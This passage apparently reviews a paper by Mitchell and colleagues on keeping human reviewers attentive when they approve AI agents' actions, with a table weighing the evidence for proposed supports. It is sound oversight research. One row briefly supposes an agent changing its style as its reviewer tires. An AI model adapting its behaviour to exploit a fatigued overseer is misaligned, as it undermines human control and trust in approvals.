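Their broader claim goes further than the evidence. It fits Bainbridge's argument and the accounts of programmers who said they had become less careful. But the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether doctors lose skill, and many reports of mental decline among users of AI agents are personal accounts. Some people suggest that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent asks permission to act. That difference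 is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

They propose six kinds of support, covering prompt design, the choice of what needs approval, monitoring of reviewers, training, working hours and the reviewer's role. They ran no experiments, and most of the supports come from earlier work in other settings.

| Support | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's | Reduced overreliance in one experiment, with mixed results since |
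| Automated checks before human review | Company tests of coding agents |
| Planted errors | Good for measuring attention, with indirect evidence that they improve it |
| Regular work without AI | Better monitoring after ten minutes by hand in a flight simulation |
| Breaks | Less tiredness, but no clear overall gain in performance |
| Tracking whether reviewers stop asking for information | New proposal, untested |
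| Tracking whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires | New proposal, untested |

Other supports depend mostly on management. An employer can stop rewarding people for the number of approvals they give, and can assign the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving. Assigning a separate reviewer is difficult with coding agents, because the programmer who wants the task finished usually approves each step. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting the agent complete a unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. This should make the changes easier to understand, but it doesn't help with actions that can't be reversed.

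Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers has a drawback. An employer who records how long each person spends on a review can use the same data to judge their performance. Reviewers who know this may leave a request open for 30 seconds without reading it, which will look like careful work in the record.
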